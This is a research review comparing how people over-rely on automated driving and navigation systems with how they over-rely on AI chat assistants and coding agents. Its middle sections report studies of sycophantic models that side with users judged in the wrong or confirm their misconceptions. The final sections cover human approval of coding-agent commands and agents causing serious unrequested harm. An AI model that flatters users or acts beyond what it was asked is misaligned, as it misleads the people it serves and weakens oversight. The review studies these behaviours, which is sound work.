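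Four correct answers are also a very short record. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment with a somewhat longer one. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The effects are large, but every radiologist began with the ten correct suggestions, so the experiment doesn't show whether the good start made any difference.

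The prediction is about rare errors, but no participant in these experiments used an assistant that was right 98 or 99 times in 100. In most of the experiments, at least a quarter of the advice contained planted errors, because studying rarer errors would have required far more participants.

### Warnings that the assistant may be wrong

Jones and colleagues told their students that the adviser "may not always be correct" and that they should think critically about its advice. The physicians in Pakistan had much more thorough preparation. Both groups still followed wrong advice, as Skitka's students did after a similar warning.

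But everyone in these experiments received the same warning or training, so the results show only that it was not enough to prevent the errors. People might have followed even more wrong advice without it. To measure a warning's effect, researchers need to withhold it from some participants, as Skitka did when she compared different instructions.

### When people notice the errors

The last prediction was that people who notice a machine's mistakes will follow less of its advice, including its correct advice. Jones and colleagues found that students did follow less advice after noticing mistakes. When students saw the correct answer after each question, an assistant that had been wrong four times persuaded only 21% of them to abandon the answer they were surest of, compared with 67% for one that had been right four times. One-line hints lost nearly all their influence after repeated errors.

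Even so, students did not always act on what they had learned. In the experiment that ended with a question they were unsure about, those with the always-wrong assistant rated its mistakes as frequent (5.6 on a scale from 1 to 7). Yet 61% accepted its last answer, compared with the about 40% who would have switched by chance.

The assistant's last answer in that experiment was correct for about half the students. Based on the published totals, students who had seen the assistant fail four times seem to have accepted this last answer about 45% of the time when it was correct and 75% of the time when it was wrong. These reconstructed figures cover only 36 students, so the higher rate for wrong answers may be due to chance. But students who had always received correct answers accepted another correct one more than 90% of the time. Repeated mistakes therefore seem to have made students much less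 likely to accept a correct answer, as predicted.

With payment and feedback, Shaw and Nave's participants became more selective instead of more distrustful in general. They followed wrong answers far less often than the comparison group (57.7% against 80.0%) and correct ones slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%). Their assistant was right about half the time, and they could work out the answers themselves with effort, so they had a reason and a way to judge each answer separately. The students whose assistant had been wrong every time, by contrast, had good reason to expect another mistake.

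Shaw and Nave always combined payment with feedback, so the payment may explain some of the improvement. Marcoccia and colleagues tested payment alone. When people gained or lost ten cents per answer, they asked the AI for advice on an average of 4.93 of the six questions instead of 5.44, and their accuracy rose from 10% to 17%. That was still well below the accuracy of people without AI.

Higher stakes can also have the opposite effect. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants with more to gain or lose took longer over their decisions, and there was weak evidence that they deferred more to wrong AI advice. Caring more about the answer does not help much if a person has no good way to judge it. Feedback therefore probably explains much of the improvement in Shaw and Nave's experiment, but nobody has separated its effect there from that of the payment.

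### Are they the same people?

Similar conditions can mislead drivers and chat users, but they may not mislead the same people. A driver who follows a guidance display past a no-left-turn sign might still be careful with ChatGPT. To find out whether overreliance in one setting predicts overreliance in the other, researchers would have to measure the same people in both.

A limited search found no experiment that compared how people respond to wrong advice from a vehicle or cockpit system and from an AI assistant. It also found no questionnaire shown to predict people's errors with both, and no test of whether a failure by one kind of system changes how much people trust the other. The search may have missed such studies.

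The closest study is *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024), which tested trust questionnaires. Each participant watched one video of an automated vehicle and one of a chatbot. In some versions, the vehicle seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing, or the chatbot claimed that 50 is bigger than 5000. The participants only watched, so the experiment measured how they judged the two systems, not whether they would have followed wrong advice from them.

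*Development of a Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale* (2024) also reports responses from the same people about several systems. In a later phase of the research, 340 participants completed the questionnaire for four systems that are unrelated to driving and don't give advice, including a robot vacuum cleaner and an automated car park.

Shaw and Nave took their trust questions from a scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for automated systems in general. In the laboratory experiment, a person whose trust in AI was one standard deviation higher had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. This shows that a questionnaire from automation research can be useful for studying chat assistants, but the questions were about AI, so the result doesn't show that trust in one's car predicts reliance on AI. Participants also answered the questions after the test, so their behaviour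 during it may have influenced their answers.

Some indirect evidence suggests that general trust in machines does not play a large role. In the experiment with hints, students accepted only about 30% of the first hints that contradicted them, even though the screen said the hints came from an AI assistant. In conversations with feedback, the corresponding figures were 61% when the assistant was giving wrong answers and 74% when it was giving right ones. If students had mainly brought their trust from other systems, they should have accepted more of the hints.

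A direct test would not be especially difficult. Researchers already running a driving simulator study could give participants one direction that contradicts a road sign, then have them answer questions with help from an assistant that is sometimes wrong. About 190 participants would give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2 between the two kinds of error. A single turn is a crude measure of how someone usually drives, so a correlation of 0.2 could reflect a considerably stronger link between the underlying habits.

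## Where does the comparison between drivers and chat users break down?

Even if the same people made both kinds of error, they might make them at very different rates. When a device directs a driver into a forbidden turn, she can see the evidence against it but has only a few seconds to act, and the device gives the same instruction whatever she thinks. Someone who asks a chat assistant about a pension has to look for the evidence but can take hours to do so, and the answer depends partly on how she phrased the question.

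### Evidence the user has to go and find

A driver can read a no-left-turn sign in about a second, but to catch a wrong answer, a chat user usually has to suspect it, find another source and decide which to believe. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot. The correct information was on the same website, but the customer would have had to look for it.

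*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) cites this case in a review of 18 studies. In most of them, people used AI for practical tasks, such as choosing a car or finding out about a symptom. The review separates doubting an answer, checking it and acting on it. Nearly all the studies measured whether people acted on the answer, but few measured doubt or checking directly.

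Sources help people reject wrong answers, while explanations alone can have the opposite effect. Blanchard and colleagues suggest this is because a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation may only make it feel complete. This fits the argument in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) that people rely on AI less when checking its suggestion takes less mental effort than solving the problem themselves.

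The account may also explain why explanations sometimes help. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations can reduce overreliance on simulated AI advice about solving mazes. A proposed route through a maze is easy to trace, but an explanation of a medical answer may be as hard to check as the answer itself. Checking citations can also take a lot of work. *VArify* (2026), which presents a tool for checking AI answers in food science, notes that citations can leave users with a lot to read.

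In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) made checking a chatbot's answers about as convenient as it is in ordinary life. Their 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot that was wrong on three. A button beside each answer opened a web search, and a browser extension recorded which pages people visited. Eighty-two people opened at least one ordinary web page (not an AI tool) for every question, while 63 never opened one. The accuracy of the chatbot's answer had no detectable effect on whether people checked it. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check.

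Opening more ordinary web pages did not make people more accurate, perhaps because the researchers had used the most common misleading answers in search results as the chatbot's wrong answers. One question asked which country had the most forest per person. The chatbot answered French Guiana, which is a French territory and not a country, and a quick search could easily have seemed to confirm it. A driver can see from a no-entry sign that the guidance is wrong, but a chat user who checks a web page may find the assistant's mistake repeated there. Yazan and colleagues also cite five experiments in which searching online made people 18% to 22% more likely to believe false or misleading news.

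The effort of checking should therefore lead people to accept more wrong advice from chat assistants than studies of drivers suggest. Not all of the increase would be overreliance, because the evidence needed to check some advice is too hard for an ordinary person to find or judge.

### Time to check

More time should make overreliance less likely, though people do not always use the time they have. The physicians in Pakistan, who had about 12 minutes per case, seem to have resisted wrong advice better than the airline pilots who faced an apparent engine fire.

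Lawyers usually have days to prepare a court filing, a professional duty to check it, and databases that show whether a case exists. Yet courts in several countries have penalised lawyers for citing cases that AI made up. According to Blanchard and colleagues, a public database of AI fabrications in legal proceedings listed 1,434 cases worldwide by May 2026. Like the newspaper reports of satellite-navigation accidents, this count doesn't show how often the error happens, because nobody knows how many lawyers used AI, checked its citations and removed the false ones.

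In another experiment from the review, Liu and colleagues planted plausible misinformation in an assistant's answers while 77 people solved quizzes, summarised articles and planned trips. Instead of checking the answers, those who over-relied most tended to copy whole paragraphs and to start without understanding the task. They sometimes hesitated over the misinformation but then accepted it.

Extra time also affects which errors count as overreliance. A driver with two seconds to respond to a misleading arrow may have no chance to catch the mistake, while a chat user who accepts an equally wrong answer after an evening's thought often had one. So even if both groups accept half of the wrong advice they get, overreliance probably accounts for a larger share of the chat users' errors.

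### Mistakes that never come to light

A driver who takes a wrong turn usually finds out within minutes. Someone who follows poor advice about a pension may not find out for 30 years, if ever. What matters for her future checking is the error rate she can see:

apparent error rate = true error rate × share of errors discovered.

Suppose a navigation device and a chat assistant are both wrong 10% of the time. If the driver notices nine in ten errors and the chat user notices only one in ten, the device will seem to be wrong 9% of the time and the assistant 1%. The chat user will have little reason to check the assistant, although it is no more reliable than the device.

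In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) found that advice on personal problems is especially hard to learn from. Their trial included 2,302 people in the United Kingdom. Most spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked whether participants had followed the advice and measured their well-being.

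The personal advice produced no lasting improvement in well-being compared with talking about hobbies. Participants who had followed the advice said it had made them feel better, and their ratings were about one point higher on a five-point scale than those of participants who had not. But the gap between those who followed suggestions and those who didn't was just as large in the hobby group. About 6% to 8% of participants in every group, including the control group, got noticeably worse on short questionnaires about depression and anxiety, so someone whose anxiety grew after she took the assistant's advice could not tell whether the advice had caused it.

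Missing feedback should make overreliance on chat advice more likely, but some chat users discover errors quickly. A programmer who pastes in faulty code may see it fail within seconds. Drivers can also lack feedback. Some in Kennedy's study could have completed an illegal turn without ever learning that they had passed a sign.

### Advice that agrees with the user

Chat assistants often adapt to what the user seems to believe, whereas a navigation device does not change its directions because the driver has a hunch. Researchers call it sycophancy when an assistant tells users what they want to hear. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 AI models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had judged the writer to be in the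 wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. In one example that The Decoder reports, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. GPT-4o blamed the park and called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

Cheng and colleagues then asked 800 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or a critical one. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or try to repair the relationship. Participants rated the sycophantic replies as better and were more inclined to use that model again. The experiment had no neutral model, so it cannot show how much of the difference came from the flattery and how much from the criticism.

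People can form false beliefs in this way even when everything the assistant tells them is true. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, asked 557 people to work out a rule for sequences of three numbers, which was that all three had to be even. Everyone saw 2-4-6 first, stated a guess and rated their confidence. An AI then gave them another sequence, and they guessed again, for three rounds in total.

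| How the AI behaved | Share who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Gave random even-number sequences | 29.5% |
| Chose sequences that contradicted the user's guess | 14.1% |
| Praised the user's thinking | 11.8% |
| Chose sequences that fitted the user's guess | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.1 with no instructions on choosing sequences | 5.9% |

Suppose a user thinks the rule is equally likely to be "any even numbers" or "even numbers that go up by two". Say that one in ten random even sequences goes up by two. If she assumes that the AI picks its examples at random, each sequence that goes up by two should multiply her odds on the narrower rule by ten. After two such sequences, she will put the odds at 100 to 1 in favour of the wrong rule. The examples are valid and her reasoning is sound, except that she wrongly assumes the AI chose the examples without regard to her guess.

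Batista and Griffiths prove a more general version of this. If the AI draws each new example from the user's own hypothesis, then

E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀),

where h is a possible rule, d₀ the first example, d₁ the AI's next one, and E the average over many users and examples. On average, in other words, users get no closer to the truth, although each becomes more confident. This differs from the errors in the driving experiments, because the user has no wrong advice to reject, and discrimination therefore cannot measure it.

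Sycophancy can also lead people to accept advice that is plainly wrong. In *Invisible Saboteurs* by Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), 24 novices each tried to fix two faulty machine-learning programs, one with a chatbot that confirmed their misconceptions and one with a chatbot that corrected them. When an interaction involved a misconception, the researchers classified it as overreliance on unhelpful answers 47.4% of the time with the sycophantic chatbot, compared with 3% with the corrective one. Participants did worse with the sycophantic chatbot and could measure their programs' performance, but 71% noticed no difference between the chatbots. Bo and colleagues designed the chatbots to be very different and encouraged people to state their beliefs, so the gap is probably larger than it would be between ordinary assistants.

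All three studies suggest that sycophancy makes users more likely to over-rely on chat advice than the driver evidence would predict, particularly when they start with a mistaken belief.

### Warmth, arguments and personal details

Evidence on the effect of an assistant's manner is weaker. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, half the participants used a chatbot that opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis and emotional language. Their odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice those of participants using a neutral chatbot, though the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to 3.9. Warmth had no detectable effect on whether people checked its answers.

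Yazan and colleagues emphasise that the effect was statistically significant only for wrong answers. But the estimate for right answers was almost the same, at 1.9 times the odds, and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). The results fit the prediction that people follow advice more often when it is presented more compellingly, whether it is right or wrong. They also somewhat resemble Large and Burnett's finding that drivers were more confident about following a trustworthy voice.

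Cheng and colleagues, however, gave 804 people either a warm, human-like reply or a neutral, machine-like one, and found that the style made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Whether the reply took their side did make a difference. People may depend more on tone when choosing between conflicting facts than when judging their own behaviour. The effect in the smaller experiment may also have been due to chance.

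Unlike a turn arrow, an assistant can give reasons and answer objections, which makes it more persuasive. Gausen (2025), in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on studies with nearly 100,000 participants, reports a gain in persuasion of 12 to 16 percentage points from frontier models. But people can also judge the reasons they are given. Landes, Francis and Everett, in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, found that people rated human advisers as more trustworthy but were equally persuaded by AI in everyday moral dilemmas. When the researchers made the AI's justifications worse, people seldom adopted its advice. Arguments can therefore increase or reduce overreliance, depending on whether the user can tell good arguments from bad ones. Jones and colleagues' students, for example, gained more from conversations with a correct assistant than they lost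 from conversations with a wrong one.

Assistants can also tailor advice to what they know about the user. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked with an AI about their relationships on five consecutive days. The AI remembered earlier conversations with one group, had questionnaire-based profiles of another, and had no personal information about a third. All three groups reported following slightly more of the advice as the days went on. In a final task, the AI suggested unusual uses for a household object, some of them impossible. Neither kind of personalisation led people to accept more of the impossible suggestions.

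People whose AI had a memory accepted more of the plausible suggestions, which would mean they were slightly better at telling plausible suggestions from implausible ones. However, the researchers had not planned this test or corrected it for the many others they ran. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, 77.7% of people reported following advice from an AI that had their personal details, compared with 73.6% when it did not. Most of that advice was probably harmless, so the small increase does not show that personalisation makes people worse at rejecting bad advice.

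### Choosing the question

Navigation devices and collision alarms give guidance whether or not the driver wants it, whereas chat users have to ask for advice. Shaw and Nave's participants, for instance, left the chat closed on almost half of the questions. Once people have asked, though, they often act on the answer. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, 75.6% of those who discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of those who discussed hobbies.

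The 75.6% cannot be compared with the share of drivers who turned past a sign, because Luettgau and colleagues did not plant wrong advice. They measured self-reported adherence to advice in general. Participants who, straight after the conversation, intended to follow the advice were more likely to say later that they had. Some may have been looking for support for something they already wanted to do. Many people also report following suggestions when they have not come with a problem, as 59.5% of the control group did.

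How often people reported following advice depended surprisingly little on the stakes. Over 60% said they had followed advice that an automated grader classed as high-stakes, meaning consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming. This suggests that people do not become much more cautious when a mistake would have worse consequences. But the researchers did not vary the stakes, and good advice is worth following whether it is to change jobs or to go for a walk.

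The user's choice of question also affects the quality of the answer. A navigation device gets its position from satellites, but an assistant may have only the information the user thinks to mention. In an experiment by Bean and colleagues, summarised by Blanchard and colleagues, AI models working alone identified a relevant medical condition in 94.9% of cases. Members of the public who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people using their usual resources. The models tested, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, are now old, but newer ones also depend on what the user tells them.

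The purpose of a question can matter as much as its content. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) gave four models six scenarios about companies that had adopted AI. Each scenario contained a correlation that was not enough to show cause and effect. Depending on the model, 91.7% to 100% of answers pointed this out when the prompt asked for an academic assessment, but only 6.7% to 18.3% did when it asked for practical advice. A follow-up request to reconsider the causal relationships restored this caution in 71.4% to 100% of cases.

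Okumura tested only models, so the experiment does not show how many managers would act on the incautious advice. But it does show how users could make omission errors. A manager who asks what to do and gets no caveat may assume that none is needed, just as a driver may assume that a silent collision alarm means a clear road. She could get the caveat by asking a different question, but only if she knew to ask it.

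Choice therefore lets people avoid some bad advice, but it probably makes them more likely to follow the advice they ask for. It also lets their own assumptions lower the quality of that advice.

### One assistant, many subjects

A navigation device makes the same few kinds of mistake again and again, and drivers can learn that it struggles with new housing estates or closed roads. A chat assistant may be excellent at recipes and poor at tax law, in the same confident style. Suppose someone asks it 95 questions about cooking, on which it is right 99% of the time, and five about tax, on which it is right 70% of the time. Its overall reliability will be

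0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 97.6%.

If she judges it by this record, she will expect about one wrong answer in 40. On tax, the rate is three in ten.

Experience in one subject should therefore make people too trusting in another, but there is little evidence that it does. None of the studies reviewed by Blanchard and colleagues compared how people treat answers on different subjects within the same experiment. They cite research on consultants at Boston Consulting Group, who used AI for some tasks it could do well and others it could not. They think it suggests that even experts may struggle to identify where AI performs poorly. But Cabrera and colleagues found that, in three different fields, people caught more errors when they had a description of where the AI tended to fail.

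Yazan and colleagues asked participants how hard they thought each question was for the chatbot. People who thought a question was hard were more likely to reject the answer, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers conclude that people may be poor judges of when a chatbot is accurate. But they had decided at random which answers would be wrong, so a question's difficulty was unrelated to whether the answer was correct. Participants also rated the difficulty after answering, when some had already found evidence against the chatbot. A better test would use errors an assistant actually made, across several subjects.

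### How often deployed assistants are wrong

In the laboratory experiments that planted occasional errors, typically between 17% and 50% of the advice was wrong. AI assistants in everyday use have no single error rate, because the rate depends on the task and on what counts as an error.

| What counts as a failure | Models | Rate | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| A potentially harmful message in a conversation about health, work, relationships or hobbies | GPT-4o | 0.09% of messages | Luettgau and colleagues |
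| Not identifying a relevant medical condition when working alone | GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ | 5.1% of cases | Bean and colleagues |
| Siding with someone whom Reddit users judged to be in the wrong | 11 models, average | 51% of posts | Cheng and colleagues |
| Giving practical advice without warning that a correlation may not be causal | Two Claude models, one GPT model and one Gemini model, all current in mid-2026 | 82% to 93% of answers | Okumura |

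The two highest rates come from cases that researchers selected to reveal a particular weakness, so they do not mean that assistants give bad advice most of the time. Errors on ordinary factual questions have become rarer. Yazan and colleagues planned to use questions that earlier AI models had failed, but current models could answer most of them, so the researchers had to write five of their six questions themselves.

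If most errors are now rare, the laboratory figures may underestimate how readily people accept a wrong answer, because someone who has met few errors has less reason to look for the next. But they may also overestimate it, because researchers need questions on which the AI's mistake is plausible and participants are unlikely to know the answer. This second problem may shrink as assistants get the easy questions right, since their remaining mistakes will more often concern questions on which sources conflict and people are unsure too.

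The laboratory figures overstate how often factual errors mislead people in daily life. Shaw and Nave's participants accepted about 73% of the wrong answers on questions where they opened the chat. With an assistant that is wrong half the time, that makes about 37 accepted errors per 100 consultations. If an everyday assistant were wrong 2% of the time and its users, being less vigilant, accepted 95% of its errors, they would accept about two errors per 100 consultations.

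### Are these only differences of degree?

Even so, drivers and chat users might make mistakes for the same reason. Okumura, for example, treats the uncritical adoption of AI advice as the automation bias that Parasuraman and Manzey described. On that view, fluent explanations and the range of subjects strengthen the bias without changing its nature. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) produces overreliance in a computer simulation from a few quantities. Task difficulty and AI quality had the most influence overall, but in the settings most prone to overreliance, the effort of checking was one of the two strongest influences. A simulation can show that such quantities are enough to produce overreliance, but not that they cause it in people.

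The argument is convincing for the effort of checking, the time available, feedback and error rates, because all of these vary in driving too. A driver in a town without street signs finds checking hard, and one with a new device has seen few of its errors. Manzey's engineering students also skipped more checks when the checks took more work. If researchers measured these factors in both settings, they could probably use results from one to predict behaviour in the other.

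Sycophancy is harder to fit into this account. The driver in the earlier example picks the right one of two turnings 80% of the time, and her display does so 90% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both will choose the wrong turning at only two junctions in 100. At the other junctions where she is wrong, the display will show the other turning, which gives her a reason to look again. If the display instead repeats her choice half the time and works as before the other half, both will be wrong at 11 junctions in 100, with no disagreement to warn her.

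No navigation device in the driver experiments changed its directions to suit the driver. So even if we treat this overlap between the user's mistakes and the machine's as one more matter of degree, we can't estimate from those experiments how much it matters.

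## Is supervising an AI agent more like following a display or monitoring a partly automated car?

Supervising an AI agent can resemble either task, depending on whether its settings require it to ask permission before each step. For the drivers and chat users described so far, nothing happened until they acted. In a partly automated car, the car acts, and the driver has to notice when to step in. A user whose agent edits files or sends emails without asking is in much the same position. If the agent has to ask first, the user is still judging advice, one command at a time.

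The likely error also changes when the user lets the agent run instead of approving each command. Approving a harmful command is a commission error, like following a wrong arrow while driving, whereas missing one while the agent runs is an omission error. When a user doesn't intervene, researchers can't tell whether she checked the work and found it sound or never looked, so here too they have to plant failures.

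### Drivers who did not take back control

In 1999, De Waard and colleagues published an experiment on automated highways, where cars would drive themselves in close formation. Twenty people rode in a simulator, in one condition only a quarter of a second behind the car ahead. When the speed control failed, they had to take over to stop the gap from becoming uncomfortably short, but only half did.

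With 20 people, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 73%. It is also unclear why the other ten did nothing. Participants rated this failure as riskier than any other condition, which suggests that some of the ten had noticed it. But they gave the ratings after the ride and may have realised the danger late. They may also have mistaken the shrinking gap for normal operation because they had already ridden so close to another car.

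De Waard and colleagues concluded that failures should be easy to notice, and that a driver who may have to step in should not have a passive role. Carmakers have mostly worked on making failures noticeable.

### Waiting for the takeover request

A takeover request signals that the automation can't handle the situation and the driver must take control. *In-vehicle Displays to Support Driver Anticipation of Traffic Conflicts in Automated Vehicles* (He, Kanaan and Donmez) tested how such requests affect drivers' attention before anything goes wrong.

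The participants were 24 novice and 24 experienced drivers. The simulated car steered and kept its distance from the vehicle ahead, but could not brake hard. Each driver met eight situations in which the traffic gave early signs of trouble. On a rural road, for example, a slow tractor made a line of cars brake one after another. In four of the eight, the car could not slow down enough by itself. Drivers could play a word game on a touchscreen whenever they liked, and a small bonus encouraged them to play as long as they drove safely.

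A third of the drivers saw only whether the automation was on. Another third also saw bars drawn on the road, which showed how hard the vehicle ahead could brake before the automation couldn't cope. If it couldn't cope, these drivers got a takeover request with beeps and a brake symbol. The last third had all this and a small map that marked the vehicles likely to cause trouble.

Drivers with the bars and takeover requests, but no map, never intervened early in their 128 situations. They took longest to look at clues such as the tractor, looked at them least, and spent the most time on the game after the clues appeared. Drivers with the basic display had 3.8 times this group's odds of intervening early or getting ready to, for instance by moving a foot towards the brake. Drivers who also had the traffic map were the most likely to anticipate trouble, with 2.6 times the odds of those with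 the basic display.

He and colleagues suggest that the requests and bars led to overreliance, but overreliance in the narrow sense is hard to establish here. Every request came when it should have, and the researchers had told drivers to take over only when necessary. In the situations where the driver had to act, those with takeover requests kept a larger gap to the vehicle ahead than those with the basic display. Relying on the absence of a request would have hurt them if one had failed to come, but the experiment did not include such a failure.

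The requests and the bars always appeared together, so we can't tell which made drivers less watchful. The map also got its information from the simulator, whereas a real car would need data from other vehicles and roadside equipment. Drivers found the automation less satisfying with the map than without it, even though the map was the display that helped them most.

Someone who waits for a request to take over may need more time than she has once it comes. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* cites an experiment in which people needed 7 to 20 seconds of video to reproduce the layout of traffic on a three-lane road. In another, drivers in a simulator took about 12 seconds to feel safe enough to take over. In the experiment by He and colleagues, the requests came only when the vehicle ahead braked or another vehicle cut in.

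### Feeling more alert than one is

Drivers may not realise that their attention has slipped. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes an experiment at Macquarie University in which people covered about six kilometres in a simulator, with or without automation. Those whose car drove itself rated their awareness of the situation higher, but they travelled further before reacting to both predictable hazards, such as a car with its indicator on, and sudden ones, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a sign.

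Tesla owners interviewed for *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* similarly said they could monitor their surroundings better with Autopilot on than when driving by hand. They may well look around more, but the Macquarie result suggests that this does not make them quicker to spot a reason to brake.

### Failures with no warning

When a car fails to detect a hazard, the driver gets no takeover request. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) had 48 drivers each face six such failures in a simulated town. In one, a pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked car.

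Three of the four groups had augmented-reality overlays. One group saw coloured boxes around everything the car had detected, so a pedestrian without a box was one the car had missed. Another saw the car's planned path, which ran straight through the hazard. The third saw both.

Drivers took over in 186 (85%) of the 218 failures with published outcomes, although six failures for each of 48 drivers would make 288. They had several advantages over the people in De Waard's experiment. Each had practised on a silent failure beforehand and then met a series of them during the drive. To count as taking over, they only had to turn the wheel by ten degrees or press the brake pedal a tenth of the way down. They still had only 1.1 seconds to spare on average.

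The boxes raised drivers' ratings of their own awareness, and the planned path raised their trust in the car. On a scale where the average was about 46, trust was 16 points higher with the path than with no overlay, and 21 points higher with both overlays. Drivers gave these ratings after each event, so the path made them trust the car more even though it had just failed to detect a hazard. Awareness was lower with both overlays than with the boxes alone, perhaps because the combined display was too cluttered.

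None of the overlays had a significant direct effect on whether drivers took over. Wang and colleagues found an indirect effect, in which drivers with overlays reported more awareness, and drivers who reported more awareness took over more often. But the drivers rated their awareness after they knew how the event had ended, and someone who has just avoided a pedestrian will naturally say she was aware of him. With only 12 drivers per display, the experiment could also have missed a real direct effect.

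### Programmers supervising a coding agent

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) is the closest equivalent study with an AI agent. Its 36 participants, who all knew at least basic Python, had an agent write code for six small programming tasks. They could read, edit or test the code, or question the agent. Before handing in each task, they had to run automatic checks, which the researchers had told them covered only basic functions.

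The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it contained an error that made the checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the last two, it contained an error that passed the checks. A failed check resembles a takeover request because the person does not have to detect the problem herself. An error that passes the checks is more like the failures in Wang's experiment.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent errors (39%). In 79% of the tasks where they missed the error, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. They readily dealt with the visible errors, but they could not move on until the checks passed.

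The 39% depends heavily on which errors the researchers chose. On one task, 8% of participants fixed the silent error, and on another 75% did. Beginners fixed 17% of silent errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Some people therefore probably missed errors they could not have recognised, which would not be overreliance in the narrow sense. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

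Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though the longer time includes fixing the code. They also spent a larger share of that time not typing when they succeeded (62% compared with 43%), possibly because they were reading and thinking. How busy people looked would therefore have been a misleading measure of how well they supervised.

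Dissanayake and colleagues expected a visible error to make people more careful on the next task. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent errors that came immediately after a visible one (other totals in the paper imply 13), but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The difference stayed statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, and it suggests that people relax again after a single success.

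But chance probably made the drop to 9% look larger than it was, because only six people had a correct task in between. Participants who had not yet met a visible failure in that round caught 39% of silent errors, so the rate should have fallen only to about that level if a failed check had merely stopped having an effect.

Seeing their results may have helped participants more. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed them how their solutions had done, and the share of silent errors they resolved rose from 28% to 51%. Practice could explain some of this increase. Participants' confidence in the code they handed in barely changed.

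### How often people say yes

Many coding agents can ask for permission before they run a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approved 97% of these prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands.

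A 97% approval rate could come from careful reviewers, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands if 99% were harmless. To test whether people were reviewing the commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for what they knew was a coding study. At some point in each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the dangerous command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

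If the testers refused safe commands as rarely as ordinary users refuse prompts, they approved 97% of safe commands and 86% of dangerous ones. That difference of about 11 points, a measure of how well they told the two apart, is close to the figures for people judging used-car prices with AI advice. The estimate is rough because it combines two different groups of people.

The testers had less reason to be careful than most users because they were working in a test environment, where a mistake could not damage anything of their own. Those who had already seen 50 prompts may also have clicked faster than the others from the start, which could explain part of the decline. And Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing the prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

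The programmer Simon Willison agrees that constant confirmation does not keep people safe, but points out that the check still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. Adding a human reviewer would not have helped much, since the testers stopped six of the 116 dangerous commands that the check allowed. Using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker because users choose the mode. Sessions with manual approval may involve riskier work, since Anthropic still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

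Users approved plans for the whole task less readily, rejecting them 39% of the time. A plan may be easier to judge than a single command, since the user knows what she wants done. But she may also reject a plan because she has changed her mind or prefers another approach, so the 39% does not show that people are good at catching dangerous plans.

### From approving to watching

People give agents more freedom as they gain experience. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let the coding agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

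The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they may not have been complacent. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.) Anthropic concludes that they had moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary.

The interruptions support this only in part. About a third corrected the agent or supplied missing technical information, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Nobody knows how many mistakes these users failed to interrupt. Users who reach 750 sessions also liked the product enough to keep using it, so they may have differed from other users from the beginning.

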